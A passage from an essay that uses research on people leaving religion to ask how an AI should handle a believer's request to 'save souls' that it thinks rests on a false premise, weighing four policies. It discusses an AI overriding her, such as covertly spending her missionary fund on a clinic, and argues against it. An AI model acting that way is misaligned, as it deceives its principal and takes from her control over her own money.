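Studies of people who leave a religion give some idea of what Ruth might want if she stopped believing in souls. *Religious residue* (2021), by the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, compared people who were religious, formerly religious, and never religious.

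In a survey of 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, religious people described themselves as the most helpful to others, followed by the formerly religious and then the never religious. Another 1,626 people from the same places could donate part of their study payment to the charity Save the Children. The formerly religious gave less than the religious but more than the never religious. In data on 31,604 people in New Zealand, volunteers who left their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

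*People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) points out that the first two studies began by asking people about their religion, which might have reminded current and former believers of religious ideals and made them more generous. The New Zealand result is also less striking than it seems, because many people with no religion volunteer too, and volunteering may be a lasting habit for anyone.

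Other studies found that some moral views and values persist after people leave a religion. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) used samples of 312, 957 and 2,071 people and found that the formerly religious again came between the currently religious and the never religious in how strongly they endorsed five kinds of moral concern, including care, loyalty and purity. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) used surveys that followed young Americans from adolescence into their twenties. It found that those who had left a religion still valued security, conformity and tradition more than those who had never had one. *'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021) reported that this was clearest among former evangelicals.

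The value most relevant to Ruth is benevolence, or concern for others. Schwadel and Hardy report in The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are ‘done’* that the formerly religious did not differ significantly from the never religious in benevolence. They also found that the longer ago people had left religion, the more their morals and values resembled those of the never religious.

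Some views change. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) found that people who left a religion became more politically liberal, based on eight samples totaling 11,017 people. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a study of 1,304 American adults, found no significant differences in moral values related to cooperation between the three groups it compared.

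We also can't assume that the loss of belief came before the change in values. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants, of whom 188 left their faith within three years. The values of those who left mostly changed no more than the values of those who stayed. But before they left, their beliefs and values already looked more like those of nonbelievers in other studies. Their values may therefore have changed earlier, and perhaps contributed to their leaving.

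In *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, Chan, Lau and colleagues found evidence from a larger Chinese sample that religion and values influence each other. Being Christian predicted that people would come to value tradition more, and valuing benevolence predicted that Christians' faith would deepen.

People can also leave a religion without giving up its concepts. Many people with no religion still believe in God. One participant in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* was terrified of going to hell for leaving the church, which makes sense only if they still thought hell might exist.

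Leaving a religion is often less of a crisis than it sounds. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) found no change in well-being among 450 Dutch people who left Christianity. But averages can hide large differences. In Hui and colleagues' study, about half of the people who left their faith had fewer psychological symptoms at first, and the other half had more.

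The evidence suggests that Ruth would probably go on caring about other people, though her values might slowly change. These studies measured general values such as tradition and kindness, so we can't infer from them what would replace her wish to save souls. She is also unlike most people who leave religion, since only 20 per cent of the formerly religious in the 2026 American study said they had been deeply committed.

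### Four ways to serve Ruth

Suppose Ruth gives the AI $100,000 and asks it to save as many souls as possible. It could follow at least four policies.

| Policy | What the AI might do |
|---|---|
| Serve the nearest counterpart | Pay for a clinic, because living people's minds are the closest things to souls |
| Serve what Ruth would want if she were better informed | Predict what she would pay for if she knew there were no souls, and pay for that |
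| Serve the wish as stated | Pay for missionaries |
| Leave the matter to Ruth | Tell her that it thinks there are no souls, then do what she decides |

Courts in England and the United States sometimes follow the first policy. If someone leaves money for a charitable purpose that has become impossible, a court can direct the money to a similar purpose. But there may be no single nearest counterpart to a soul. Ruth believes the soul is what has experiences, what God judges, and what survives death. The AI believes that the brain has experiences, that a person's character is the closest thing to what God would judge, and that nothing survives death. A clinic would protect people's brains, while a school might do more for their characters.

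The AI could divide the money between the two. That might satisfy Ruth if she cares about people's lives in general, but not if she cares mainly about what happens after death. The Arbital article links to a simpler version of this problem, in which someone asks for orange juice and there is none. You should probably bring lemonade if they are thirsty, but not if they are baking an orange cake.

The second policy comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If we know it is in box B, giving him box A doesn't really help him, since he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Similarly, the AI could say that Ruth wants to help people and is only mistaken about how.

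However, Fred will agree as soon as he opens the boxes, while Ruth may never see anything that changes her mind. Yudkowsky calls a prediction about someone's wishes "short distance" if they would readily agree once somebody explained it, and "medium distance" if they would need a long education first. He thinks people helping their friends should act only on short-distance predictions, because they are bad at predicting beyond that and too ready to interfere. On this view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. A prediction about what Ruth would want without her religion is at least medium distance.

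A defender of the policy could reply that a powerful AI might predict people much better than their friends can, and Yudkowsky says that different precautions apply to people and to AIs. He also argues that people with opposite worldviews could agree on the policy in advance. In his example, Islamist programmers and an atheist programmer would each want the other's AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, because each side expects better information to support its own view.

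That is a good reason for Ruth to accept the policy before anyone knows what the AI will conclude about souls. But once the AI has concluded that souls don't exist, she has to trust both that conclusion and the AI's prediction about her. The AI's skill at other things is no better evidence about souls than its skill with sick goats was evidence about purpose.

An AI can follow the third policy if it gives souls even a small chance of existing. If it were certain there are no souls, it would expect every plan to save none and couldn't choose between them. Suppose it thinks the chance is 1 per cent, and that if Ruth is right, missionaries would save 500 souls and the clinic would save 10. It then expects the missionaries to save 5 souls on average and the clinic 0.1. The chance of souls existing makes both numbers smaller but doesn't change which is larger, so the AI can serve Ruth's wish without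 sharing her worldview.

This policy is a problem because Ruth wants to save souls above all. If the AI took this literally, it would spend her money on missionaries even if her daughter needed an operation, because no number of operations could outweigh the smallest chance of saving a soul. It would do this even though it thought the money was 99 per cent certain to be wasted. But few people mean "above all" so literally. Religious people often do things they think God forbids, which suggests that they also give weight to other things. The AI could give some weight to the other things Ruth evidently cares about and still pay for missionaries with money she has set aside for them.

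The fourth policy lets Ruth decide how literally she meant it. Its main weakness is that she may decide badly. She may not understand why the AI thinks there are no souls, and the way it explains this could influence her choice. She could also ask for something harmful. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish but grants it when Fred insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. If people could always reject what their better-informed selves would want, Americans in 1800 could have prevented much that we now approve of, such as interracial marriage.

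These are good reasons to limit the policy, but not to abandon it. The AI can refuse to take part in anything seriously harmful, and Ruth's authority over her own money doesn't give her authority over other people's marriages. Yudkowsky also thinks predictions about what people would want in the distant future should count more as reasons to stop something than as reasons to do it. By the same principle, the AI could refuse to help Ruth give away money her family needs for food, but it shouldn't secretly spend her missionary fund on a clinic.

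It seems best to let Ruth decide how to spend the $100,000. If she still chooses missionaries and the AI is right about souls, the money could have done more good elsewhere. But an AI that overruled her and was wrong would have sacrificed what she cares about most.

If the AI can't ask Ruth, perhaps because she has died, it has to rely on one of the other policies. It should first look for evidence of what mattered to her, and then try to predict what she would have wanted without her religion. If she had once written that the money should go to a hospital if the mission closed, that would be better evidence than any general theory about the nearest counterpart to a soul.
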